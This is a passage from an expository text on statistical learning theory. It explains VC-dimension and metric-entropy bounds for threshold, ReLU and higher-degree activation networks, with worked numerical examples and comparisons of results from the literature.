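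Whether the error bound needs a smaller factor, $\log\log(n/V)$, depends on how the three training sets overlap. Hans Simon had earlier proposed a vote among functions trained on the first third of the data, the first two thirds and all of it. His error bound contained this factor, and Aden-Ali and colleagues show that it can't be removed for some classes. Their own high-probability bound for three separate blocks contained a similar factor, but Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the bound without it.

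The factor $\log n$ also returns at the fast rate for smooth classes. Sahoo, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions*, study generative networks that learn to transport random noise into data by minimising a squared error. Apart from the error of the best network in the class, their bound is of order $p\log(An)/n$, where $A$ collects the weight size, $J$ and the constants of the loss. The bound contains $\log n$ even though they use Dudley's integral. To get a rate of $1/n$, they consider only functions within a distance of about $\sqrt{p/n}$ of the best one, so the chain starts at that resolution instead of at 1. At that resolution, the logarithm of the size of a grid for the whole class is already about $p\log n$, and the chain no longer includes the coarser levels that would otherwise contribute most of the integral. Their lower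 bound on the number of examples, of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ for an average squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, contains no logarithm, so it remains open whether the logarithm in the upper bound is necessary.

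## Networks of threshold units

A threshold unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Because the output jumps, a network of such units has no finite Lipschitz constant $J$, so a grid over its weights gives no bound. Counting the labellings that the network can produce on a finite set of inputs does give one. A threshold network with $p$ weights and thresholds has a VC dimension of at most order $p\log p$ at any depth. Thomas Cover proved this in the 1960s, and Wolfgang Maass proved in 1994 that the logarithmic factor cannot be removed in general.

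### Counting labellings one unit at a time

A single unit with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ parameters, namely $d$ weights and one threshold, and its VC dimension is also $d+1$. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, extend the analysis from one unit to a network. They order the $U$ units so that each receives only network inputs and the outputs of earlier units. Let $p_i$ be the number of parameters in unit $i$, let $p=\sum_{i=1}^{U} p_i$, and fix $n\ge p$ inputs.

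The first unit can label the $n$ inputs in at most $(en/p_1)^{p_1}$ ways. Once we know what it outputs on all of them, the second unit receives $n$ fixed lists of numbers, and it can label these in at most $(en/p_2)^{p_2}$ ways. Continuing to the last unit and multiplying, we find that the number of labellings is at most

$$\prod_{i=1}^{U}\Big(\frac{en}{p_i}\Big)^{p_i}\le\Big(\frac{eUn}{p}\Big)^{p}.$$

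The product is largest when all units have equally many parameters, which gives the right-hand side. If the network shatters the $n$ inputs, it produces all $2^n$ labellings, so $2^n\le(eUn/p)^p$. Write $r=n/p$ for the number of points per parameter and take the $p$-th root:

$$2^r\le eUr.$$

For a single unit this fails once $r$ passes 3.1, so the capacity per parameter is a constant. For large $U$ the limit on $r$ is $\log_2U$ plus a much smaller term. Baum and Haussler give the slightly looser bound $V\le2p\log_2(eU)$. This is at most of order $p\log p$, since a network has no more units than parameters.

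The logarithm comes from the factor $U$. If all $p$ parameters belonged to one unit, the count would be $(en/p)^p$. Dividing the parameters among $U$ units multiplies this count by up to $U^p$, because each unit labels all $n$ inputs separately although it has only about $p/U$ parameters. This could easily be an overcount, since the product includes every pattern of outputs inside the network, and many of these patterns may lead to the same final labels. Baum and Haussler wrote that they did not know whether the logarithm could be avoided.

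With threshold units in place of ReLUs, the running example has $U=24{,}576$ units and $p\approx25$ million parameters, so $\log_2 p\approx24.6$ and $\log_2 U\approx14.6$. Solving the inequality gives $r\le20.4$, so the network can shatter at most about 510 million points.

### How a weight comes to carry log p bits

The lower bounds known before Maass's work were linear in $p$. Eric Baum had shown that one hidden layer of $h$ units on $d$ real inputs can shatter about $hd$ points, roughly one per weight. *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension Bounds for Two- and Three-Layer Networks* (Bartlett, 1993) proved linear lower bounds for all two-layer threshold networks and some three-layer ones. Many people expected the VC dimension of a network to be of order $p$, since the VC dimensions of its individual units add up to $p$.

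Maass (1994), in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, disproved this with a three-layer network that works as a lookup table. Let $s$ be a power of 2. Each input consists of three blocks that are all zeros except for a single 1 in each, at positions $a$, $b$ and $c$. The first two blocks have length $s$ and the third has length $\log_2s$, so there are $s^2\log_2s$ inputs. Suppose each input has an arbitrary label. For given $a$ and $b$, the $\log_2s$ labels form a binary number $g(a,b)$ between 0 and $s-1$, and the network has to output its $c$-th digit.

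We assume for now that no value occurs twice in a column, meaning among the $g(a,b)$ with the same $b$. Each value $i$ then occurs in exactly one row of column $b$, and the network stores that row's number as a weight $w_{i,b}$. For each $i$, one threshold unit outputs 1 if $a\ge w_{i,b}$ and another outputs 1 if $a\le w_{i,b}$. Both units output 1 only for the value in row $a$.

Here is one column for $s=4$, with the numbers 2, 0, 3 and 1 in rows 1 to 4, read at $a=3$:

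| Value $i$ | In binary | Stored weight (its row) | Output of $a\ge w$ | Output of $a\le w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 01 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

To find the first binary digit, a unit in the next layer adds the outputs for the values 2 and 3, whose first digit is 1. The sum is 3, but it would be 2 if the correct value were 0 or 1, so a threshold of 3 recovers the digit. In general the sum is $s/2+1$ if the digit is 1 and $s/2$ if it is 0. The third block of the input selects which digit's unit may pass its result to the output.

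Arbitrary labels can put the same number into a column twice. Maass therefore writes each half of a column as the bitwise exclusive-or of two half-columns without repeats. It is always possible to fill these in one row at a time, because each filled row rules out at most two of the $s$ values for the next one. This takes four tables instead of one. The complete network shatters all $s^2\log_2s$ inputs and has at most $17s^2$ weights when $s$ is at least 64.

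Every stored weight is a whole number between 1 and $s$, so it holds $\log_2s$ bits, which is about half of $\log_2p$. A constant fraction of these bits determines labels. With $s=1{,}024$, the network has 16.9 million weights and thresholds, of which 8.4 million depend on the labels, and it shatters 10.5 million points. That is less than one point per parameter, counting the fixed weights. The number of points per parameter does grow logarithmically, but it passes one, and so beats the old linear bounds, only at $s=2^{17}$, when the network has about 275 billion parameters.

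With 64-bit weights, the discretisation trick bounds the VC dimension by $64p$, which is linear in $p$. Usvyatsov (2019) calls this somewhat unsatisfying. The bound also does not help numerically, because $64p$ is about three times the $20.4p$ obtained by counting labellings in the running example, and Maass's network with $s=1{,}024$ needs only about ten bits per weight.

### Which architectures reach the bound

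Many other networks contain Maass's network, because their surplus weights can be set to zero. The VC dimension is therefore of order $p\log p$ for fully connected networks with $d$ inputs, on the order of $d$ units and any fixed depth of at least three layers, provided that the number of units in the first hidden layer is proportional to $d$ and the second hidden layer has at least $4\log_2 d$ units. This holds even if the inputs are restricted to zeros and ones.

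With real inputs, two layers are enough for the VC dimension to grow faster than linearly in $p$. Sakurai proved this in 1993, and Anthony and Bartlett (2009), in *Neural Network Learning*, state it for fully connected networks with $d \ge 3$ inputs and fewer than $2^{d/2-2}$ units. For two-layer networks with inputs of zeros and ones, Maass, in *Perspectives of Current Research about the Complexity of Learning on Neural Nets*, listed as an open problem whether the VC dimension is always linear in $p$.

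Sakurai's constants are much better than Maass's. Sakurai's *Tight Bounds for the VC-Dimension of Piecewise Polynomial Networks* gives a lower bound of roughly $\tfrac12p\log_2h$ and an upper bound of $p\log_2h$, where $h$ is the number of hidden units. Maass's survey says Sakurai found the exact constant for real inputs, but the bounds he summarizes in this later paper differ by a factor of about two. For networks of depth four, the bounds in Sakurai's *On the VC-Dimension of Depth Four Threshold Circuits* (1993) differ by a factor between 2 and 2.7 when the number of units is large.

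Schmitt (1999), in *On the Sample Complexity for Nonoverlapping Neural Networks*, found that threshold networks in which every node has at most one outgoing connection have VC dimension of order $d\log d$ on $d$ inputs. The logarithmic factor therefore appears even when no two units share an intermediate result.

But no theorem of this kind can hold for every architecture. Anthony and Bartlett give the example of a three-layer network with $k$ units in the first layer and more than $2^k$ in the second. With $2^k$ units, the second layer can already compute every function of the $k$ bits it receives, so any more units add parameters without increasing capacity.

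In the running example, the best lower bound and the upper bound still differ by a factor of almost 500. The first layer is large enough for Maass's construction only up to $s=64$, which gives 24,576 points. A linear bound in Anthony and Bartlett's book guarantees about 1.05 million points, one for each weight of the first layer, while the upper limit is 510 million. The gap is this large mostly because these constructions make no real use of the later layers.

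The lower bounds also hold for sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Multiplying all weights and thresholds by a large constant makes the rise so steep that the network reproduces the threshold network's labels on any finite set of inputs. The proof of the upper bound does not extend to sigmoid units, because it counts patterns of unit outputs and a sigmoid unit has infinitely many possible outputs.

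### Why depth adds no factor

The VC dimension of threshold networks lacks the factor $L$ found in that of ReLU networks because each threshold unit outputs a single bit. Once we know which units of a layer output 1 on each of the $n$ inputs, the layer's exact weights have no further effect on the network's outputs on those inputs. Each parameter therefore enters the product of counts once, and the exponents add up to $p$ regardless of the number of layers.

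Bartlett and colleagues prove their upper bounds for both kinds of network with one argument, which makes it clear why the bounds differ. After they fix which linear piece each ReLU is on, its output still varies with the weights before it. They must therefore count the first layer's weights again at every later layer, and the exponents can add up to order $pL$. For threshold units, depth appears in the bound only as an added $L$, which is 24 points in the running example.

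Consider a weight with the binary digits $0.b_1b_2b_3$. A threshold unit that compares it with one half outputs $b_1$. The next layer receives the same bit for $0.101$ and $0.110$, so no amount of further computation can recover $b_2$. A unit with real-valued output could pass on the remainder $0.0b_2b_3$, and a later layer could read the next digit from it. (Adding such linear units to a threshold network can bring the factor $L$ back.)

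Maass's network extracts $\log_2s$ bits from a weight by comparing the weight with $s$ different values of $a$, which takes many inputs but no extra layers. As with the clipped line, raising one weight changes its unit's output at most once per input, so on $n$ inputs the weight can produce at most $n+1$ patterns, or $\log_2(n+1)$ bits. A network cannot shatter many more than $p\log_2p$ points, so for the largest shattered set this limit is only slightly more than $\log_2p$ bits.

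### Ten examples per weight

Baum and Haussler wanted to tell practitioners how large a network to choose for a given training set. They proved that if

$$n\ge\frac{32p}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{32U}{\varepsilon}$$

and the network labels at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon/2$ of the examples correctly, then its true error is almost certainly at most $\varepsilon$. The number of examples grows like $1/\varepsilon$, as in the noiseless case, because the training error has to be small.

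Here $\log U$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ are added, giving the single logarithm $\log(U/\varepsilon)$. They would have been multiplied if Baum and Haussler had first computed the VC dimension and then substituted it into the classical bound of order $V\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. Usvyatsov gets a similar saving from the VC density, the power of $n$ at which the number of labellings grows. For a fixed threshold network, the density is $p$, without a logarithm. Using the density doesn't remove $\log U$ from the worst-case gap, which is still of order $\sqrt{V/n}$.

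For practical use, Baum and Haussler dropped the constant and the logarithm, leaving about $p/\varepsilon$ examples, or ten per weight at 90% accuracy. The engineer Bernard Widrow had already proposed this rule of thumb, and Baum and Haussler reported that it seemed to work fairly well. They also showed that when a network is pruned during training, the number of examples it needs depends mainly on the number of weights it keeps and only logarithmically on the size of the original network.

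The running example has one million training examples. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the rule gives a required sample size of 250 million, and the theorem gives 128 billion. If only 1% of the weights are nonzero after training, the theorem's figure falls to about 3 billion.

Later networks often had far fewer than ten training examples per weight. AlexNet, which won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, had about 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images, or about 50 parameters per image. Large language models are closer to the old ratio. DeepMind trained its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, released in 2022, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 20 per parameter. But DeepMind chose that ratio to make the best use of a fixed computing budget, and neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent examples.

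None of this contradicts the theorems. The upper bound gives a number of examples that is always enough. Baum and Haussler's lower bound applies to networks with one hidden layer. It shows that with fewer than about $p/(32\varepsilon)$ examples, or 0.3 per weight at 90% accuracy, every learning algorithm has at least a 1% chance of missing the target accuracy on some worst-case data distribution.

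## ReLU networks with unrestricted weights

A threshold unit passes one bit to the next layer, while a ReLU passes on a real number, which can carry many bits. The VC dimension of a ReLU network can therefore grow with depth even if the number of parameters stays the same. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the largest VC dimension $V$ of a ReLU network with $p$ parameters and $L$ layers satisfies

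$$c\,pL\log(p/L)\le V\le C\,pL\log p$$

for constants $c$ and $C$, as long as $L$ and $p/L$ are not too small. The weights may be arbitrarily large.

The earlier bounds were much further apart. Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum proved an upper bound of order $p^2$ in 1995. Peter Bartlett, Vitaly Maiorov and Ron Meir proved one of order $pL\log p+pL^2$ in 1998, together with a lower bound of order $pL$. Maass's threshold networks had already given a lower bound of order $p\log p$. These lower bounds showed that a factor of $L$ or a factor of $\log p$ could appear, but not that both could appear for the same network.

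### Labels in the digits of a weight

The 1998 lower bound and the newer one both store labels in the binary digits of weights. Suppose we want a network to reproduce an arbitrary table of labels with $s$ rows and $t$ columns. Each input marks one cell with a block of $s$ entries, all 0 except for a 1 at the cell's row, and a block of $t$ entries that marks the column in the same way. We write each row's labels after a binary point to get a number between 0 and 1, and use these $s$ numbers as weights.

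Here is a table with three rows and four columns:

| Row | Labels | Stored weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.6875 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.0625 |

Suppose the input marks row 1 and column 3. The first layer is a single unit that multiplies the row block by the three stored weights and adds up the results. Only one entry of the block is 1, so the output is 0.6875.

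The next few layers extract two digits by determining which quarter of the interval from 0 to 1 contains 0.6875. It lies in the third quarter, which begins at 0.5, so the first two binary digits are 1 and 0. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 2, the value of the binary number 10, leaves 0.75, which contains the remaining digits. A second block of layers repeats the step on 0.75, which lies in the last quarter, so the remaining digits are 1 and 1.

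The network now has all four digits $b_1,\dots,b_4$ and has to output the one in the marked column. For each column $c$ it computes $\max(0,\,x_c+b_c-1)$, where $x_c$ is the column's entry in the input. This is 1 if the column is marked and its digit is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum over the columns is therefore the label of the marked cell, which is 1 here.

A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of a quarter. It can use a ramp that rises between two neighbouring multiples of $2^{-t}$ instead. The stored numbers are all multiples of $2^{-t}$, so the ramp gives the same values on them as the jump would. The ramps need weights of about $2^{t+2}$, or 64 in this example.

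Changing the table of labels changes only the three stored weights, so the same architecture can produce all $2^{12}$ tables. It therefore shatters the 12 inputs, and in general it shatters $st$ inputs.

### Reading several digits at once

The 1998 construction extracts one digit per block of layers. Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian extract $r$ digits per block, and this is what adds the logarithm. A block has five layers whatever the value of $r$. It tests $2^r$ subintervals in parallel, so it needs $(11+r)2^r+2r+2$ parameters. The complete network has $3+5k$ layers, where $k=t/r$ rounded up, and

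$$2+s+4t+k\big[(11+r)2^r+2r+2\big]$$

parameters. In the small example, going from one digit at a time to two reduces the number of layers from 23 to 13 and raises the number of parameters only from 133 to 137.

The savings matter more for large networks. Take 25 million parameters and 23 layers, almost the size of the running example, which leaves room for four blocks. The more digits each block extracts, the more labels fit into each stored weight, but the fewer parameters remain for storage:

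| Digits per block $r$ | Digits per stored weight $t$ | Parameters in the four blocks | Inputs shattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 112 | 100 million |
| 5 | 20 | 2,096 | 500 million |
| 10 | 40 | 86,104 | 997 million |
| 14 | 56 | 1.6 million | 1,308 million |
| 16 | 64 | 7.1 million | 1,147 million |

At $r=18$ the blocks alone would need 30 million parameters. The best choice, $r=14$, gives 52 shattered inputs per parameter. By the Baum-Haussler inequality, no threshold network with 25 million parameters, whatever its depth, can shatter more than about 31 inputs per parameter.

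For the general theorem, Bartlett and colleagues set $r=\tfrac12\log_2(p/L)$. Then $2^r=\sqrt{p/L}$, and the blocks together use about $\sqrt{pL}$ parameters, up to a logarithmic factor, which leaves nearly all $p$ parameters free to store labels. Each parameter holds about $rL/8$ digits, so the network shatters roughly $\tfrac1{16}pL\log_2(p/L)$ inputs. The factor $L$ appears because each block passes the remainder to the next. The logarithm comes from the number of digits extracted at once, since a layer with about $2^r$ units can extract $r$ of them.

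### The limit of digit extraction

The number of linear pieces limits how many digits any ReLU network can extract from a weight. To extract the last of $t$ binary digits, a network must output alternating zeros and ones as the stored number runs through its $2^t$ possible values, so its output must cross the level $\tfrac12$ at least $2^t-1$ times. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, which crosses a level at most once on each piece where it is not constant, so the network needs about $2^t$ pieces.

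Depth is the cheapest way to make pieces. A fixed module that computes a tent, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0, produces $2^j$ pieces when we apply it $j$ times in a row. But a layer can multiply the number of pieces only by a constant times the number of connections entering it. With $p$ parameters spread over $L$ layers, the product of these factors is largest when the layers are equal, and Bartlett and colleagues obtain

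$$t\le L\log_2\frac{26\,p}{L}.$$

For 25 million parameters and 24 layers, this allows at most 592 digits per weight, about ten times as many as the best network in the table extracts. Since a network can store digits only in its $p$ weights, digit extraction can improve the constant in the lower bound but not the order $pL\log(p/L)$. This argument alone does not bound the VC dimension from above, because a network might shatter inputs in some other way.

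### Counting early weights many times

The upper bound on $V$ applies to every possible method. We fix $n$ inputs and treat the network's outputs on them as functions of its parameters. The sum entering a first-layer unit is linear in that unit's weights. The parameter values where one of these sums changes sign divide the parameter space into regions, and each first-layer ReLU is on for a fixed set of inputs throughout a region and off for the rest. Within each region, the sums entering the second layer are polynomials of degree at most 2 in the parameters of the first two layers. Their sign changes divide the region into smaller ones, and the same step repeats at each later layer, with polynomials of degree at most $i$ at layer $i$.

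A theorem that Hugh Warren proved in 1968 limits the number of pieces at each step. In the form needed here, $N$ polynomials of degree $D$ in $q\le N$ variables can have at most $2(2eND/q)^q$ different sign patterns. Layer $i$, with $m_i$ units, has one polynomial per unit and input. Let $q_i$ be the number of parameters in layers 1 to $i$. Multiplying over all layers, we find that the network can label the $n$ inputs in at most

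$$\prod_{i=1}^{L}2\Big(\frac{2e\,n\,i\,m_i}{q_i}\Big)^{q_i}$$

ways. The exponents add up to $\sum_i q_i$, compared with just $p$ for a threshold network.

Bartlett and colleagues define the effective depth as

$$\bar L=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{L}q_i,$$

and the product then gives an upper bound on $V$ of order $\bar L\,p\log U$, where $U$ is the number of units. The sum $\sum_iq_i$ counts a parameter in the last layer once and one in the first layer $L$ times, since it can influence the signs at every layer after it. Effective depth is therefore near 1 if almost all parameters sit in the last layer and near $L$ if they sit in the first.

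Suppose a 24-layer network has 90% of its parameters in one layer and the rest spread evenly over the others. Its effective depth is 22.8 if the large layer comes first and 2.2 if it comes last. The upper bound is roughly ten times larger in the first case, although the depth and parameter count are the same. The lower bound fits this pattern, since the digit-extraction network has nearly all its parameters in its first layer.

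In the running example, where all layers are equally large, the effective depth is 12.5 and the bound with its explicit constants is about 8.2 billion, or 325 per parameter. This is 16 times the limit for a threshold network of the same architecture. With a million training examples, $\sqrt{V/n}$ is about 90 for this $V$, so the bound is useless as a limit on a gap between error rates.

### The logarithm is of the width

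When all $L$ layers have width $m$, the network has about $m^2L$ parameters, so $p/L$ is about $m^2$ and $\log(p/L)$ is about $2\log m$. This suggests that the logarithm comes from width rather than from the total number of parameters. But the network in the proof has a different shape. In the table's best case, its first unit has more than 23 million inputs, whereas the running example's layers have width 1,024.

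A network of uniform width can store its numbers differently. *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) describes how to draw a piecewise linear curve through $m^2L$ chosen points with width of order $m$ and depth of order $L$. One hidden layer makes about $m$ bends in the curve. Each of the roughly $m$ units in the next layer adds a bend wherever its input crosses zero, which can happen about $m$ times, so two layers suffice for about $m^2$ points. The network adds up such pieces along its depth to cover all $m^2L$ points.

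The height of the curve at each point is a stored number. A layer of width $m$ can extract about $\log m$ digits, and about $L$ such layers extract $L\log m$ digits from each number. The whole network therefore stores about

$$m^2L\times L\log m=m^2L^2\log m$$

digits, or about $L\log m$ per parameter.

A lower bound of this order on the VC dimension also follows from how well ReLU networks can approximate functions. Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth*, build for any whole numbers $a$ and $b$ a network architecture of width $81(a+2)$ and depth $11b+20$. By adjusting its weights, it can approximate every function on the interval from 0 to 1 with Lipschitz constant 1 to within

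$$\varepsilon=\frac{131}{a^2b^2\log_3(a+2)}.$$

Shen and colleagues bound $V$ from below by dividing the interval into equal pieces and putting a small spike on each, pointing either up or down. If the spikes are a little taller than $\varepsilon$, an approximation within $\varepsilon$ must have the right sign at the tip of every spike. The network can therefore produce every pattern of signs at the tips, so $V\ge1/(9\varepsilon)$, which is of order $m^2L^2\log m$.

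The constants are poor, though. A fully connected network of this width and depth has so many parameters that $b\log_3(a+2)$ must reach about 85 million before the bound guarantees even one shattered input per parameter. The bound also requires at least 31 hidden layers, so it does not apply to the running example.

At fixed width the logarithm disappears altogether. The upper bound $pL\log p$ does not show this, because $p$ still grows with $L$. But Bartlett and colleagues also prove an upper bound of order $pU$. They write the sign of the output as a logical formula built from polynomial inequalities that describe which ReLUs are on. About $3^U$ inequalities are enough, and the VC dimension of such a formula is at most of order $p$ times the logarithm of their number. There is no further logarithm. With width $m$, the two upper bounds together give

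$$V\le C\min\{m^2L^2\log(mL),\;m^3L^2\}.$$

If $m$ is constant, the second expression and the lower bound $m^2L^2\log m$ are both constant multiples of $L^2$, so the VC dimension of a fixed-width network is of order $L^2$. Since $p$ is then proportional to $L$, this is also of order $p^2$, which matches the old bound of Goldberg and Jerrum. According to *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022), the VC dimension of ReLU networks reaches order $p^2$ only when the width stays fixed and the depth grows.

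If instead $L$ is at most a fixed power of $m$, then $\log(mL)$ and $\log m$ are of the same order, and the bounds match again. The bounds differ only if the width grows without limit but more slowly than any power of the depth. Nagler lists this case as open. The difference is small at ordinary sizes. In the running example, $\log(mL)$ is 10.1 and $\log m$ is 6.9.

All these lower bounds concern a single well-chosen set of inputs. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that a network of any depth needs at least on the order of $N$ parameters to fit every labelling of every set of $N$ distinct inputs. Yang and Yang (2026) contrast this result with the VC dimension in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*. The factor $L$ can return when there is a minimum distance between inputs. For inputs in a unit ball of fixed dimension, at least $\delta$ apart, Yang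 and Yang construct networks of width $m$ and depth $L$ that fit any labels from $C$ classes, with $m^2L^2\log m$ of order $N(\log(1/\delta)+\log C)$.

### Giving a threshold network real numbers to pass on

If depth matters because layers pass on remainders, then it should begin to matter in a threshold network once a few of its units can do the same. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks*, proved that it does. (The Heaviside function is the jump from 0 to 1 that a threshold unit computes.) They took threshold networks of width $m$ and depth $L$ and added $\ell$ linear units, which output their weighted sum unchanged, to every hidden layer except the last. For $\ell$ between 1 and $m$, the VC dimension is of order

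$$\max\{m^2L,\;m\ell L^2\},$$

up to a factor of $\log(mL)$.

We can get the same expression by counting regions as before. Each layer has about $m^2$ weights entering threshold units, and each of these weights counts once, as in a pure threshold network, giving $m^2L$. Each layer also has about $m\ell$ weights entering linear units. These still affect the real numbers that later layers receive, so they count again at up to $L$ later layers, giving $m\ell L^2$.

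A network of width 1,024 and depth 256 has about 268 million parameters. With up to four linear units per layer, its VC dimension is about equal to its parameter count, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. On the same basis, the VC dimension is about 16 times the parameter count with 64 linear units per layer, and 256 times with 1,024, which is the full factor $L$ of a ReLU network.

Kong and colleagues also studied threshold networks with skip connections, which feed the original input directly to every hidden layer. The VC dimension of these networks is only of order $m^2L$, again up to a logarithm. Skip connections do help when the input consists of a few real numbers. Without them, the output can change along any straight line through the input space at most as many times as the first hidden layer has units, however many layers follow. For $d$ real inputs, the VC dimension is then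 at most of order $m^d$, which can be far smaller than the number of parameters in a deep network. But skip connections carry only the input, and the labels are stored in the digits of the weights. A later layer can't extract those digits unless some unit passes the remaining ones forward.

### Activations of higher degree

The squared ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and squares the rest, is a piecewise polynomial activation of degree 2. For piecewise polynomial activations of degree 2 or more, the best lower bound is still $pL\log(p/L)$. The upper bounds are the 1998 bound of order $pL^2+pL\log p$ and the newer one of order $pU$.

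The term $pL^2$ comes from the degrees of the polynomials in the layer-by-layer count. With a ReLU, the degree at layer $i$ is at most $i$, so its logarithm is small. With a squared ReLU, the degree can roughly double at every layer, so its logarithm can grow in proportion to $L$. This multiplies the $pL$ from the exponents by $L$.

This makes no difference for shallow networks. When $L$ is at most of order $\log p$, the term $pL^2$ is at most of order $pL\log p$, and the upper and lower bounds agree up to constants. At 25 million parameters $\log_2p$ is 24.6, so the running example is at the edge of this range. At fixed width the bound $pU$ is of order $pL$, so there is again no gap. The question is open for networks that are both deep and wide. With 1,000 layers and 25 million parameters, the terms $pL^2$ and $pL\log_2p$ differ by a factor of about 40.

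Bartlett and colleagues write that closing this gap will require a technique other than digit extraction. Their theorem rules out further progress by digit extraction for piecewise linear networks, but for degree $D\ge2$ it limits the number of digits per weight only to order $L^2\log D+L\log(p/L)$. If a network could extract $L^2$ digits from each of about $p$ weights, the lower bound would rise to $pL^2$ and match the 1998 upper bound. The theorem does not rule out such a network, but no one has built one.

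Results that depend on these bounds are weaker for higher-degree activations. Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022), in *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm*, prove a lower bound on the error of networks that approximate functions. Ignoring logarithms, the bound depends on $pL$ for ReLU networks but on $p^2$ for activations of degree 2 or more, so it is smaller for the higher-degree networks, which may not be able to achieve it. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) still uses upper bounds of order $p^2$ and $pL^2\log p$ for powers of the ReLU.

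## ReLU networks with bounded weights

Limiting the size of the weights does not change the VC dimension of a ReLU network. If a network has weights and offsets of up to 50, dividing every weight by 50 and the offsets of layer $i$ by $50^i$ makes them all at most 1. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so this rescaling divides the output of layer $i$ by $50^i$ and the final output by $50^L$, which leaves its sign unchanged for every input. Networks with weights of at most 1 can therefore produce every labelling that networks with unrestricted weights can.

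The weight limit $B$ matters when the values of the outputs count as well as their signs, as they do in regression. The natural measure is then the metric entropy. Recall the formula of Ou and Bölcskei: for $B\ge1$, $\varepsilon<1/2$, and width and depth of at least 60, the entropy lies between two constant multiples of

$$m^2L\,\big[\,L\log((m+1)B)+\log(1/\varepsilon)\,\big].$$

The upper bound also holds for smaller networks. Both bounds hold whether we measure the distance between two networks by their largest difference or by an average difference over the unit cube of inputs.

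### What each part contributes

Since $m^2L$ is roughly the number of weights, the bracket gives the number of digits per weight. In the running example with $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the first term is 240 binary digits and the second is 7, before constants. Here is how these figures change when one quantity changes at a time:

| Change to the running example | Weights | First term | Second term |
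|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 million | 240 | 7 |
| Depth 48 instead of 24 | 50 million | 480 | 7 |
| Width 2,048 instead of 1,024 | 101 million | 264 | 7 |
| $B=2$ instead of 1 | 25 million | 264 | 7 |
| $\varepsilon=0.001$ instead of 0.01 | 25 million | 240 | 10 |

Doubling the depth roughly doubles both the number of weights and the number of digits each one needs, so the total number of digits almost quadruples. Doubling the weight limit adds only one digit per layer to each weight, which increases the total by 10%.

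The bracket is the logarithm of the ratio of the output range to $\varepsilon$. A unit adds up at most $m$ inputs and an offset, each multiplied by at most $B$, so a layer can increase the largest value by a factor of $(m+1)B$. After $L$ layers the output can be as large as $((m+1)B)^L$, or about $10^{72}$ in the running example. The theorem therefore gives the class about the same entropy as a family of $p$ independent numbers with that range.

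For networks with at most $s$ nonzero weights, Ou and Bölcskei prove an upper bound with $s$ in place of $m^2L$. Their lower bound for these networks has $\sqrt{s/L}$ in place of $m$ inside the logarithm, so it can be slightly smaller than the upper bound.

### How an error in a weight grows

The upper bound comes from rounding every weight to a grid, so we need to know how much the rounding can change the output. Take two networks with the same architecture whose weights and offsets differ by at most $\eta$. Let $e_i$ be the largest difference between their outputs at layer $i$.

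This difference has two sources. The units of layer $i$ have slightly different parameters, and they apply them to inputs as large as $((m+1)B)^{i-1}$. They also receive slightly different inputs, and their weights magnify that difference by at most $mB$. Together,

$$e_i\le(m+1)B\,e_{i-1}+(m+1)^iB^{i-1}\eta .$$

Since $e_0=0$, the outputs differ by at most

$$e_L\le L(m+1)^LB^{L-1}\eta .$$

Every layer contributes the same amount to this bound, because an error in the first layer grows through the later ones, while an error in the last layer multiplies inputs that have already grown. The VC bound for ReLU networks, by contrast, counts parameters near the input more heavily.

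To keep the output within $\varepsilon$, we need a grid spacing of $\varepsilon$ divided by $L(m+1)^LB^{L-1}$. In the running example this takes 252 binary digits after the point, of which 240 come from $(m+1)^L$, about 5 from the factor $L$ and 7 from $\varepsilon$. Counting the grid points and simplifying gives the upper bound in the theorem, with a constant of 30.

For all 25 million weights, this comes to about 6.3 billion binary digits. A computer with 64-bit weights stores only a quarter as many, so simply counting the networks it can represent gives a better bound here.

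### Layers that barely stretch their input

The figure of 240 assumes the worst case, in which all the weights in a layer act in the same direction. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix of ones, for instance, makes a vector of equal entries 1,024 times longer. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. *Approximation speed of quantized vs. unquantized ReLU neural networks and beyond* (2022) notes that $\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le r^L$ if every layer has an operator norm of at most $r$, and treats limits on the norms of whole layers as a more realistic assumption.

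We can redo the error calculation with $r$, leaving the offsets aside. Changing every entry of a matrix by at most $\eta$ adds a matrix with an operator norm of at most $m\eta$. An input from the unit cube has length at most $\sqrt d$. The layers before the change stretch the input by at most $r$ each, and the layers after it stretch the error by at most $r$ each. Changing all $L$ matrices therefore changes the output by at most

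$$L\,m\sqrt d\;r^{L-1}\eta .$$

The running example has $d=1{,}024$, which gives the following numbers of digits per weight. The resolution adds another 7 in each row.

| Operator norm $r$ of each layer | Binary digits per weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 23 |
| 2 | 43 |
| 64 (typical for random weights of $\pm1$) | 158 |
| 1,024 (all weights equal to 1) | 250 |

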